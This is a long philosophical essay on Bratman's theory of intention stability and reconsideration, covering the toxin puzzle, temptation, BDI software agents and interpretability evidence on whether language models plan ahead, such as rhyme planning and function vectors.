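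In his 1992 paper on stability, Bratman sorts news by how it bears on a plan. Some news forces a person to reconsider. If the accountant learns that the office network will be down all Friday, she can't rationally go on intending to send the budget then, because she believes she can't do it. Other news, such as a further reason to send it on Friday, normally doesn't affect the plan. Much news falls between these two kinds. Bratman imagines that he has chosen a play over a piano concert, and then either hears about a string quartet on the way to the theatre or finds when he arrives that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. He calls such news a "prima facie trigger", which gives him some reason to reconsider but doesn't oblige him to.

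Donald Davidson compared an intention about the future to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now knows. On that view, once the theatregoer's information changes, his intention gives him no reason to stick to the play. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and that other plans come to depend on the first. If the theatregoer has booked a table near the theatre and told friends to meet him there, he has to rework those arrangements before he can properly assess going to the quartet instead. So it can be reasonable for him to see the play even though he would have chosen the quartet if he had reconsidered. Bratman treats this result as central to the idea that an intention commits a person to acting.

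### Judging habits by their results

People rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate, and anyone who did so regularly would get stuck deliberating. Mostly they rely on habits of stopping to think about some kinds of news and ignoring others. Bratman therefore assesses reconsideration on two levels. He counts a habit as reasonable if its expected long-run effect on how well the person satisfies her rational desires is good enough. He then counts reconsidering or not reconsidering on a particular occasion as reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. If such a habit led the accountant to ignore the news about the train, it was reasonable of her to ignore it.

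If it was reasonable to form the intention on Monday, and reasonable at every point since then not to reconsider it, then it is still reasonable to have it on Friday, and therefore reasonable to act on it.

A habit of seldom reconsidering plans can save time, and it also makes a person easier to plan with. In Bratman's example, if he knows that a friend seldom reopens lunch appointments, he will be more willing to make them with her and to go out of his way to keep them. People who want partners for joint projects therefore come under social pressure to be steady. Steadiness also lets a person rely on herself. Someone starting a book has to make sacrifices early on, and they make sense only if she can count on not treating every setback as an excuse to reconsider the project.

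A habit of not reconsidering plans also has moral drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Hilary Bok and Sarah Paul on the risk that people with this habit become insensitive to moral reasons that arise along the way.

### The charge of rule-worship

J. J. C. Smart's complaint about rule-worship, raised earlier against the requirements of consistency and coherence, is also an objection to the two-level view. Suppose promise-keeping is a good rule because of its results, and someone has made a promise to a dying man on a desert island, but breaking it would do more good. Smart asks how she can ignore the results in this case if results are the reason for having the rule.

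The accountant can face the same question. On Thursday morning she learns that the finance department will release a template on Monday that does the whole revision in ten minutes, and that the client won't look at the budget before Tuesday. She can see at once that waiting would be better, even after allowing for the trouble of changing her plans. Her habit of sticking to her plans is a good one in general, but it would be odd to call her reasonable for following it here.

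Bratman restricts the two-level view to cases that aren't obvious, and only in those do a person's habits settle whether she should reconsider. When it is obvious to her that reconsidering would lead to a change worth the trouble, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she must reconsider, just as she must when she learns that the action is impossible. Bratman does not simply require every reasonable habit to include an exception for obvious cases, because if habits are judged by their long-run results, one without the exception might sometimes do better.

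Edward McClennen had defended what he called "resolute choice", in which people stick to a plan when a general policy of sticking to such plans benefits them. Bratman read this as the two-level view without the restriction. In a 1993 reply, McClennen and Laura DeHelian rejected that reading. On their account, a resolute planner compares whole courses of action, including carrying them out. She evaluates later steps as parts of the plan that serves her best, so she is not accepting a rule for its results and then suppressing a calculation that goes against it. McClennen and DeHelian argued that this way of planning reduces Smart's problem as much as Bratman's restriction does, and that nothing in Bratman's central analysis prevents him from adopting it.

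McClennen and DeHelian also objected to Bratman's use of different standards for people and machines. Bratman conjectures that the designer of an artificial agent can build in whatever habits work best in the long run, with no restriction for obvious cases. Because the designer justifies the habits and the machine only follows them, no single agent has to accept a habit for its results while ignoring the results in front of it. This distinction depends on the machine being unable to assess its own habits. An artificial agent that can assess them is in the same position as the accountant.

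### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner confirms the intention, he will pay you tomorrow morning. You keep the money even if you then change your mind and don't drink.

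Forming the intention is harder than it sounds. By the afternoon the money will be in your account or it won't, and drinking can't affect that. You will then have a strong reason not to drink and no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or a hitman to make sure you drink.

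Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. If an intention were just an inner command, you could win the prize by giving yourself the command at midnight.

McClennen changes the case so that the scanner also tests whether you would carry out the intention without reconsidering. He argues that Bratman ought to recommend drinking, because Bratman values habits that help a person coordinate with her own later self, and a person who sticks to such plans ends up a million dollars richer. Bratman replies that the case falls under his restriction because drinking is obviously pointless by the afternoon, since if you deliberate then, you are choosing between a painless afternoon and a miserable one.

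David Gauthier proposed a different test, which MacIntosh (2022) sets out. Gauthier holds that rational choice aims at making one's life go best, so the correct way to deliberate is the one that makes it go best. A person should not carry out a plan if she expects to end up worse off than if she had never made it. On the afternoon, you should therefore compare drinking the toxin with the life you would have had without the plan. You'd be rich and briefly ill instead of poor and well, so you should drink. The test also forbids carrying out a failed threat, such as one to ruin a rival by badly harming yourself, because you would end up worse off than if you had never made the threat.

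A defender of drinking still has to explain where the reason to drink comes from, and, as *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) points out, that reason must outweigh the reasons for refraining. Gauthier finds it in the benefits of the whole plan, but by the afternoon you have those benefits whether or not you drink. Bratman's reasoning is hard to reject once the money is in the bank, but people who accept it and know that they do never collect the million.

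### Temptation and later regret

Bratman's restriction looks too permissive when the judgement that seems obvious is unreliable. Suppose that before a work dinner on Wednesday, the accountant resolves to stop at one glass of wine so that she can work well on Thursday. At the dinner, a second glass seems clearly worth a slow morning, but on Thursday she will again think that one glass was the right amount. If her judgement at the table decides the matter, she should drink the second glass. Bratman's exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement helps here, but he needs to explain when people have such a reason.

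The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on temptation compare several answers, starting from two assumptions. The first is that it is rational to form an intention only if one can expect that carrying it out will be rational. The second, the standard view, is that what is rational at a given moment depends on how one ranks the options at that moment. A "sophisticated" chooser accepts both assumptions. She foresees that she will rank the second glass higher, so she can't rationally resolve to refuse it. A "strongly resolute" chooser rejects the standard view and acts on her earlier ranking, so she refuses the glass, but the notes compare her to a machine locked into its plan.

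Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, looks to how the person will feel once the plan is over. Under his no-regret condition, sticking to a resolution in the face of temptation is rational only if both of these hold:

- if she stuck to it, she would be glad of it at the end of the plan;
- if she abandoned it, she would regret that at the end of the plan.

The accountant meets both conditions. The toxin drinker meets neither, because she would be ill all evening, would gain nothing by drinking, and wouldn't regret it if she didn't drink. Bratman can therefore say that people should keep an intention to resist the wine but drop an intention to drink the toxin.

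It is less clear why Thursday's feelings should have authority over Wednesday's choice. According to Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Bratman first stressed the practical need for stable intentions and later appealed to what gives an attitude the authority to speak for the agent. Hinchman grounds stability in a person's trust in her earlier self, so the regret that matters to him is at having betrayed or misplaced that trust. The condition also works poorly for plans that change the planner, because someone who sticks to a foolish plan may be glad of it at the end merely because she has grown used to the life it gave her.

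For Richard Holton, a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Those desires tend to change her judgement as well as tempt her. If she has resolved to drink only one glass of wine at dinner and reconsiders once she is there, she will probably conclude, sincerely, that a second is worth it. Her best defence is a disposition not to reconsider in response to the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. She can still remember the resolution, and even think about the wine, without reconsidering whether to have more.

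This also changes what counts as weakness of will. Philosophers have traditionally described it as acting against one's better judgement, but Holton describes it as revising a resolution too readily. The accountant can do that while acting as she now judges best.

In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) asks why the accountant's perspective at the moment of acting doesn't decide what is rational for her, if she would abandon the resolution on thinking it over. He answers that committing oneself involves expecting to be "swept along" by a story one is already taking part in. Holton can answer more simply that a good disposition makes her refusal reasonable, but then he needs Bratman's two levels, and Smart's objection applies to him too. Holton's position is still easier to defend than McClennen's, because the accountant has independent evidence that her judgement at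 dinner is poor, whereas nothing is wrong with your judgement on the afternoon when you are due to drink the toxin.

### Can an intention create a reason?

Although intentions are stable, Bratman denies that having one gives a person an extra reason to act. If it did, people could create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Suppose the accountant's reasons narrowly favour spending Thursday on the budget, but she foolishly decides to go to the workshop. If her decision counted as a further reason to go, it might tip the balance, and going would become the right choice merely because she had wrongly chosen it.

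Decisions often change a person's reasons indirectly. If she has paid for the workshop and a colleague has arranged to share a taxi with her, she has reasons to go that she lacked before. But those reasons come from the payment and the taxi arrangement, and the objection is about whether her intention alone gives her a reason to go.

The two-level view seems open to the same charge, since it makes acting on an old intention reasonable in some cases where a fresh look would favour something else. It avoids the worst version of the charge because its first step requires that the intention was reasonable to form. The foolish decision about the workshop fails that requirement, and having reasonable habits about when to reconsider does not change that.

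The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for Bratman's original theory. If the benefits of a habit count in favour of each act that follows from it, then intentions create reasons, and the bootstrapping problem returns. If they don't, the theory seems to recommend "rational irrationality", a useful tendency to do unreasonable things. In 1987 Bratman leaned towards the second option and tried to soften it by distinguishing the perspective of a person reasoning within her plans from that of someone assessing them from outside.

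Bratman later adopted John Broome's idea that the requirements govern combinations of attitudes. The accountant can cure means-end incoherence by dropping the end, so nothing follows about what she has reason to do. This idea works well for means-end coherence but is harder to apply to stability. A person who gives up her plan for no reason on Wednesday has coherent attitudes on Thursday, so any fault lies in the change itself. Some philosophers accept that intentions can be reasons, but only when the action would have been rational anyway. A decision could then break a tie between nine and ten o'clock, but it couldn't give someone a reason to carry out a foolish plan.

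### Stability as a rule for software

Computer scientists had to turn stability from a matter of good habits into an explicit rule that a program could follow. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, a compatibility filter screens out options that clash with the agent's plan. The filter override runs alongside it and lists the conditions under which a clashing option should be considered anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the relevant part of its plan and weighs it against the option, though it may well decide to keep the plan.

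They illustrate the design with a robot called Rosie, which repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a dead display and takes along a new picture tube. On arrival it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. This triggers the override, so Rosie reconsiders and saves the cost of a tube. In another scenario, Rosie finds that it could repair the old tube. Weighing repair against replacement takes a long time, and repair turns out to be only slightly better, so Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube straight away. Rosie is "cautious" in both scenarios, meaning that a clashing option makes it reconsider, but reconsidering is worthwhile only in the first.

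Rosie is "bold" when it ignores an option that clashes with its plan. Suppose it notices a spare tube of a different type on site but carries on with its own. If the spare is slightly better and the comparison is easy, Rosie does worse by ignoring it. If the comparison would have kept Rosie from other important work, Rosie does better by ignoring the spare, even though the spare is better. Designers can't eliminate both kinds of mistake, because a more sensitive override leads to more needless deliberation and a less sensitive one leads to more missed opportunities. An override that triggered deliberation only when it would produce a worthwhile change would in effect have made the decision already, so the deliberation would be unnecessary.

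Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, approached stability by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their basic notion is a persistent goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if:

- *x* has the goal that *p* will be true later;
- *x* believes that *p* is not true now;
- *x* will not drop the goal before coming to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

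To intend an action is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of having done it while believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition rules out accidental success. If the accountant leans on her keyboard and sends the file without noticing, she has not carried out her intention to send it.

An agent with a persistent goal is stubborn. If the client cancels the project on Wednesday, the accountant must still keep trying to send the budget, because she has neither sent it nor found that she can't. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent fanatically committed. To allow for such cases, Cohen and Levesque add a relativized version, in which the agent may also drop the goal when it stops believing some further condition, such as that the client wants the budget.

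Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are a family of software agents that grew out of Bratman's theory. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three types by when they drop an intention. The table applies each type's rule to the budget.

| Agent | Keeps the intention until it | If sending becomes impossible | If the client cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | believes it has sent the budget | Keeps it | Keeps it |
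| Single-minded | believes it has sent the budget, or no longer believes it can | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | believes it has sent the budget, or no longer has the goal | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded agent drops an impossible intention because of a further assumption, that an agent has goals only among the options it believes to be open. Rao and Georgeff (2013) explain this assumption in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*. These rules determine when an agent drops an intention, but not how often it should stop to check whether its goals have changed, which was the question about Rosie.

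Researchers studied that question in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette implemented the override there. The agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than its current target by at least a set margin. When it deliberates, it can use a fuller estimate that also takes distances into account:

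value of hole *h* = score of *h* ÷ (distance from agent to *h* + 2 × total distance from *h* to the tiles needed)

In an invented example, the margin is 5 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 20 points. The hole is three steps away, and the one tile needed to fill it is one step from the hole, so the estimate is 20 ÷ (3 + 2) = 4. The agent does not consider a new hole worth 24 points, because the difference is smaller than the margin. It does consider a hole worth 30, but if that hole is eight steps away with a tile one step from it, the estimate is 30 ÷ (8 + 2) = 3, and the agent keeps its plan. The override is useful because comparing two scores takes less work than estimating routes.

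Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents that differed only in how often they reconsidered. A cautious agent deliberated afresh at every tick of the clock, a bold agent finished its current plan first, and others fell in between. In a slowly changing world the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones wasted time on deliberation that changed nothing. In a world that changed very fast, the cautious agents did best. So no single degree of stability suits every environment, which fits Bratman's decision to judge habits by their results. Cariani notes that a clock is a crude guide to when to think, since it ignores what has changed. (He would also rather call the bold agents "stubborn".)

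### The price of thinking again

An invented example shows what these results have in common. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of news warrants a change of plan, *g* the gain if it does, and *c* the cost of thinking it over. Reconsidering pays on average only if

*p* × *g* > *c*

Suppose the accountant receives twenty pieces of news in a year that might bear on her plans. Two of them warrant a change, each saving her three hours. Considering any one item takes half an hour. The expected saving from a typical item, *p* × *g*, is 0.1 × 180 = 18 minutes, less than the 30 minutes it takes to consider. If she reconsiders every time, she spends 600 minutes to save 360, a net loss of four hours over the year. If she never reconsiders, she loses no time, but she misses both useful changes.

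Reconsidering only when an easily checked cue is present can work better than either habit. If five of the twenty items come from the client himself, including the two that matter, and she reconsiders only those five, she spends 150 minutes to save 360. Cariani similarly recommends that artificial agents reconsider when an alternative is much better in at least one respect that they can check with almost no effort, such as price or distance, even if they don't know how good the alternative is overall.

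The formula also shows that the case for stability depends heavily on *c*. If thinking took the accountant one second, she should reconsider whenever the chance that a change was warranted exceeded 1 in 10,800, so she might as well reconsider every intention.

### When replanning is nearly free

According to Cariani, Pollack and Ringuette themselves thought that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. Cariani doubts that deliberation will take little computation in general. An agent on a small grid can compare all its options, but an agent that is writing a script or deciding when to change the subject of a conversation has no fixed list of options to compare, so a fast computer doesn't necessarily make the choice easy.

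*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, goes further and denies that people plan in the way Bratman describes, however much effort thinking takes. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions by comparing the outcomes it expected with those it got. In the model-based version, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then simulate sequences of actions and choose the one with the best expected outcome.

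The evidence comes from tasks with several stages. A person's first choice affects which options she is likely to have at the second stage, where another choice may bring a reward. If she plans by simulation, her first choice should depend on how likely it is to lead to each set of options and on what she could gain from them. Experimenters often find this pattern, and when they change the probabilities or the rewards, first choices change too.

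According to the abstract, two of Bratman's claims are doubtful if planning is simulation. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before detailed planning. But a simulating agent deliberates by planning, so its intention forms at the same time as the detailed plan at the earliest. The second is that an intention moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. But a simulating agent evaluates an end by running through the means to it, and so selects both together. On this view, the accountant decided to send the budget on Friday partly because she had already imagined getting the travel figures on Wednesday.

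That is a plausible account of how people often decide. Bratman can accept much of it, because a person may look ahead at possible means before she settles on an end and still leave most of the details open. The experiments are also short, so they show how people choose when the next stage is moments away and provide less evidence about what stays with a person between Monday and Friday. The objection would be serious if people reran the whole simulation at every step, so that Monday's choice influenced Friday's only through memory of its results. Reinforcement learning doesn't require that. The abstract itself mentions "options", bundles of small actions that an agent selects as a unit, and in the standard theory an option can run until a stopping condition is met. An agent that completes such a bundle without re-evaluating it shows a modest kind of stability.

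Even if an agent could simulate everything afresh, instantly and without effort, other people would still rely on its plans. The client has arranged a meeting for ten on Friday because he expects the budget at nine. If the agent moves the delivery to noon for some small advantage, the client has to rearrange his morning, however easily the agent can replan. This is why Bratman counts the benefits of coordination separately from the time and effort that thinking takes.

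An agent that replans constantly could try to answer this point by counting the client's inconvenience in its calculations. It would then usually stick to nine o'clock, because moving the delivery would do more harm than good. But the client has to decide on Monday whether to rely on the agent, and he can't see the calculations it will make on Thursday. He can much more easily rely on an agent that he knows seldom reopens such questions. Small errors in the calculations make the constant replanner even less reliable. Suppose, as another invented case, that nine and noon are almost equally good and that each fresh calculation has a 60% chance of ranking nine higher. If the agent recalculates once a day from Tuesday to Friday, the chance that nine ranks higher every time is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

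So quick, easy deliberation weakens the argument from limited time but leaves the argument from other people's reliance largely intact. But an agent has little reason to resist reconsidering its plans if nobody depends on it and its judgement is as good later as it was when it made them. Where others do rely on a plan, the agent's steadiness is useful to them, but they can't demand it as they could if the agent had made them a promise.

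## Planning and settling on an option within one response

The accountant had from Monday to Friday to keep or drop her plan, whereas a language model may write a reply in seconds. That is still long enough for an internal state to work like an intention. If a model settles on words before writing them, some internal state should represent those words and steer the text towards them.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks for such states in a preprint called "Intention-like representations in language models?". According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, he compares two kinds of internal state with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, and gets a mixed result. He goes through the comparison in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, where he acknowledges a large debt to Bratman. The five marks are:

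- *Directive function.* A belief is supposed to match how things already are, while an intention works to bring something about.
- *Distance in time.* People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- *Abstraction.* A dancer may intend an exact series of movements, while a jobseeker may intend only to find something well paid.
- *Commitment.* An intention settles the choice between competing options and resists reconsideration.
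- *Planning.* An intention prompts a search for means and rules out options that conflict with it.

Williams doesn't offer these marks as a definition. He thinks a state could have some of them and lack others, in which case there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether a system has intentions.

### A state that makes a model carry out a task

A language model given the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", and then the word "up", will usually produce "down" without being told to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the internal state that represents the task.

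A model has a stack of layers, each of which updates its internal state at every token. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They ran the model on many lists of correct pairs and averaged each head's output.
2. They ran it on lists with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
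3. During these runs they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct lists, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They picked the heads with the largest effects across many tasks. For each task, they added up those heads' average outputs to get a list of numbers, which they called a function vector.

For example, if the model gives "down" a probability of 0.10 with a shuffled list, and replacing one head's output raises it to 0.25, that head's effect is 0.15.

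They then added the vector to the model's internal state while it processed a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, such as giving opposites or naming capitals, the accuracy of Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2% to 83.8%, and that of the much smaller GPT-J from 5.5% to 57.5%. They counted only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

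The vector has a strong effect in the early and middle layers and very little in the late ones, which suggests that it doesn't simply contain the answer and that later computation has to turn the task into a particular word. Others have built on this finding. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) derives function vectors differently, from how heads depart from their average behaviour on a given task.

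### A rhyme represented before the line begins

A model writing the second line of a couplet could improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the last word early and write towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigated which of these Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

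The researchers studied the model's internal states by building a more readable copy of part of its computation. The copy breaks those states into features, each of which tends to be active for one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Features for the rhyming sound had helped activate them.

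An active feature may have no effect on the output, so the researchers also intervened in the original model. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended with "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyming feature, and with "habit" when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature instead.

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the last one, so the model stopped building a comparison with "like". In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and turned up a feature for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

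Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude's own line ended with "night", but with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. So the experiment shows that such planning happens, but not how common it is.

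### Do these states direct anything?

Williams finds some evidence of directive function in both cases, because researchers can produce the behaviour by inserting the state. He also sees two complications.

"Function" has a thin and a rich meaning. A state's function in the thin sense is what it causes within the system, and in the rich sense it is the effect that explains why the system has the state, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A model learning to predict the next word of existing text isn't producing any text of its own, so training may have favoured the "rabbit" state because it helps with prediction, with its power to steer writing as a side effect. Developers also train many models on text that the models themselves generate, and there is a stronger case that states that arise this way have a directive function in the rich sense. The rich sense matters because,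 according to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), an influential approach to what AI states represent appeals to functions that come from a system's causal history.

The same features can also be active while a model is still reading the user's message. The model produces no text at that stage, so the features may only describe what the message is about. Williams suggests that the same state could describe the subject at one moment and direct what the model writes at another.

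It is also unclear whose aim the state represents. A novelist writing a murderer's lines has to keep the murderer's plan in mind, and the plan shapes every line, but the novelist does not intend to kill anyone. A model could similarly represent what a poet writing a poem like this one would aim at. The interventions can't rule this out, because a representation of someone else's aim could steer the text just as well. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object more generally that matching internal states to beliefs or intentions is too fragile a method unless it is grounded in behaviour.

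### How far ahead, and how abstract

Williams thinks both kinds of state show some range in distance and abstraction, though he leaves open how far the range extends. Both do well on abstraction. "Give the opposite" applies to any word that has an opposite, and Claude's version of this state works across languages. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model then gave synonyms in English, French and Chinese. For this to work, they had to turn the new features up to six times their normal strength.

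The time spans involved are short. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, so they don't seem to persist throughout a response. Planning for rhymes reaches a little further. In the couplets studied in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. Ma and Rui also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict upcoming words in ordinary text from a model's internal state. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. The tests used open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may plan further ahead.

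Planning to say something differs from planning to do it, however far ahead a model plans its words. Suppose that features for "Friday" and "nine" are active before the assistant produces the first word of "I'll send you the revised budget on Friday at nine". The model has then planned the end of a sentence, and it completes that plan by writing the sentence. Representing the budget as something it still has to send requires a different state.

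### Planning towards an end

Williams considers the rhyme study fairly strong evidence of planning. The goal of rhyming activates candidate words, much as an end prompts a search for means, and a candidate word then affects the words that lead up to it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by these two effects. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to produce a suitable lead-up. The second condition excludes many cases. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it would have produced "is" without that representation.

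Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must produce "an" before it can produce "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and removing its features for "accountant" made it more likely to choose the wrong article. In models that failed, boosting those features to five times their usual strength often fixed the error. Couplets were harder, and although the larger models rhymed more than half the time, they seldom planned far ahead.

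Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about planning after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a different rhyme, they calculated the average difference between its internal states at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added this difference at a single token. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its end. They also deleted the first line and the final rhyme, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle of the line had been leading up to it.

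Whether such interventions work depends on where in the text they are made. Ma and Rui replaced a model's internal state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, 63% of lines then took the other poem's rhyme, an estimate based on five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost none did, even though a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. These two models drew on the last word of the first line throughout. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of the larger Gemma models, while steering at the last word worked in all 23 models.

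The two teams largely agree about what happens, but only some of it resembles an intention. A poet could look back at "grab it" before choosing each word of her second line and write a line that rhymes and makes sense without having picked its ending in advance. Most of the open models seem to work more like this. Gemma 3 27B and Claude carry something forward from the line break that the later words depend on, which is closer to having a plan.

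Researchers have also found plans in the internal states of models that choose actions. In one navigation task, probes recovered a rough map of the surroundings and information about the agent's next steps. As the model reasoned, its internal states encoded less about the general layout and more about what it needed for the next move. This is roughly how a partial plan gets filled in. However, probes alone don't show that the model uses the information they recover.

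Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests a simpler choice by intervening on the model's internal state. The researchers showed Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended with A. They told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch before answering with one letter. At the end of the prompt, Claude's internal state strongly represented "repeat" if the outcome had been happy and "switch" if it had been sad. Swapping these representations reversed Claude's answer in both cases.

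### Biased towards an ending without settling on it

Williams thinks these states resemble intentions least in commitment. At the end of the first line, "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both affect what follows. A person who intends to meet a friend for lunch does not also intend to be on a plane at that hour. Williams says a model that represents both endings is biased towards one but hasn't settled on it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) shows how easily being biased towards a word is confused with settling on it. It defines planning as deciding on the rhyming word in advance, then describes Claude as planning for two possible words.

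Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose Claude has produced "His hunger was" and the next word will be either "like" or "a":

| Next word | Chance of this word | "Rabbit" then ends the line | "Habit" then ends the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| like | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Before the draw, the chance that the line will end with "rabbit" is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69, and the chance for "habit" is about 0.27. If the software draws "a", "habit" becomes the most likely ending. The "rabbit" features do affect the outcome, because without them the chance of "like" might have been only 0.2. But a poet who had settled on "rabbit" and then written "a" would look for another way to get to "rabbit", perhaps "a match for any rabbit's".

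The difference remains even when the outcome is certain. If the software always takes the most likely word, as it did in the original rabbit example, the line in this table ends with "rabbit" every time, but the "habit" features are still active and raising the probability of a different ending. The rule for picking words has fixed the outcome, and the model may have no state that has ruled out the alternative. Conversely, a person can be fully settled on a plan that she has only a 69% chance of carrying out.

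Bratman's video-game player is in a similar position. He guides missiles at two targets, knowing that he can't hit both, and tries for each without intending to hit either one in particular. He may still intend to hit one or the other. Likewise, Claude may have settled on ending the line with a rhyme for "grab it" and left the word open, as the accountant settles on sending the budget before deciding whom to ask for the figures. Plans are usually partial, so Claude could have settled on something even while several candidate words are active.

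This is the best reply to Williams, but the experiments don't yet support it. They show that the rhyming features make rhymes more likely. To show that the model had settled on rhyming, experiments would have to find that it rejects an otherwise better ending because that ending doesn't rhyme, and that it finds another way to rhyme when researchers block the easy one.

The evidence from Anthropic's later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is mixed. In the choice between A and B, only the fitting strategy was strongly present, which looks more like a selection than a bias. But the answer came right after, so the experiment didn't test whether the selection would hold against a competing option. The researchers also asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "rugby",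 Claude answered "Rugby". Across fourteen such categories, though, the strength of each candidate inside the model tended to match its rank as a possible answer, which looks like a ranked list with one option ahead. The researchers see some competition between representations, but say it is unclear whether it resembles the sharp, all-or-nothing selection that some neuroscientists find in the brain.

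Williams accepts that further work might find a state that selects one of the candidates. But he suspects a deeper obstacle, because models keep many features active at once and their task may only require biasing the output.

### Does a sampled word or a written decision settle it?

Sampling settles the choice of word only when the model carries out the action. A defender of the model could still count this as settling on an option, since "habit" is ruled out once the software has drawn "rabbit" and added it to the text. But if the accountant had no view on whether to send the budget until her finger hit the key, she did not intend on Monday to send it. Sampling an earlier word such as "like" does narrow down the endings in advance, but it isn't a decision about the ending, just as a wrong turn limits where a driver can be by noon without being a decision about where to go.

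*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses "intention" for a model's entire internal state before the first token, and describes generation as collapsing that state into a single text and discarding most of its richness. This is nearly the reverse of Bratman's usage. A state that could produce many different replies resembles the accountant's mind while she is still deliberating, whereas Bratman uses "intention" for what she has once she settles on an option.

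A decision that the model writes out is a more promising candidate. The reasoning before the visible answer might include "I'll end the line with 'rabbit'". This sentence picks one option before the action and stays in the context for the rest of the response, where every later word can depend on it. People fail to act on some of their intentions, so the sentence could still count as an intention if it raised the chance of "rabbit" from 0.69 to only 0.98. A sceptic could call that increase merely a stronger bias, but what the model does with the sentence matters more. The sentence works like an intention if the model goes on to look for ways to reach "rabbit" and no longer considers "habit". If the model next writes "or maybe 'habit'" and starts again for no reason, the sentence was only a suggestion.

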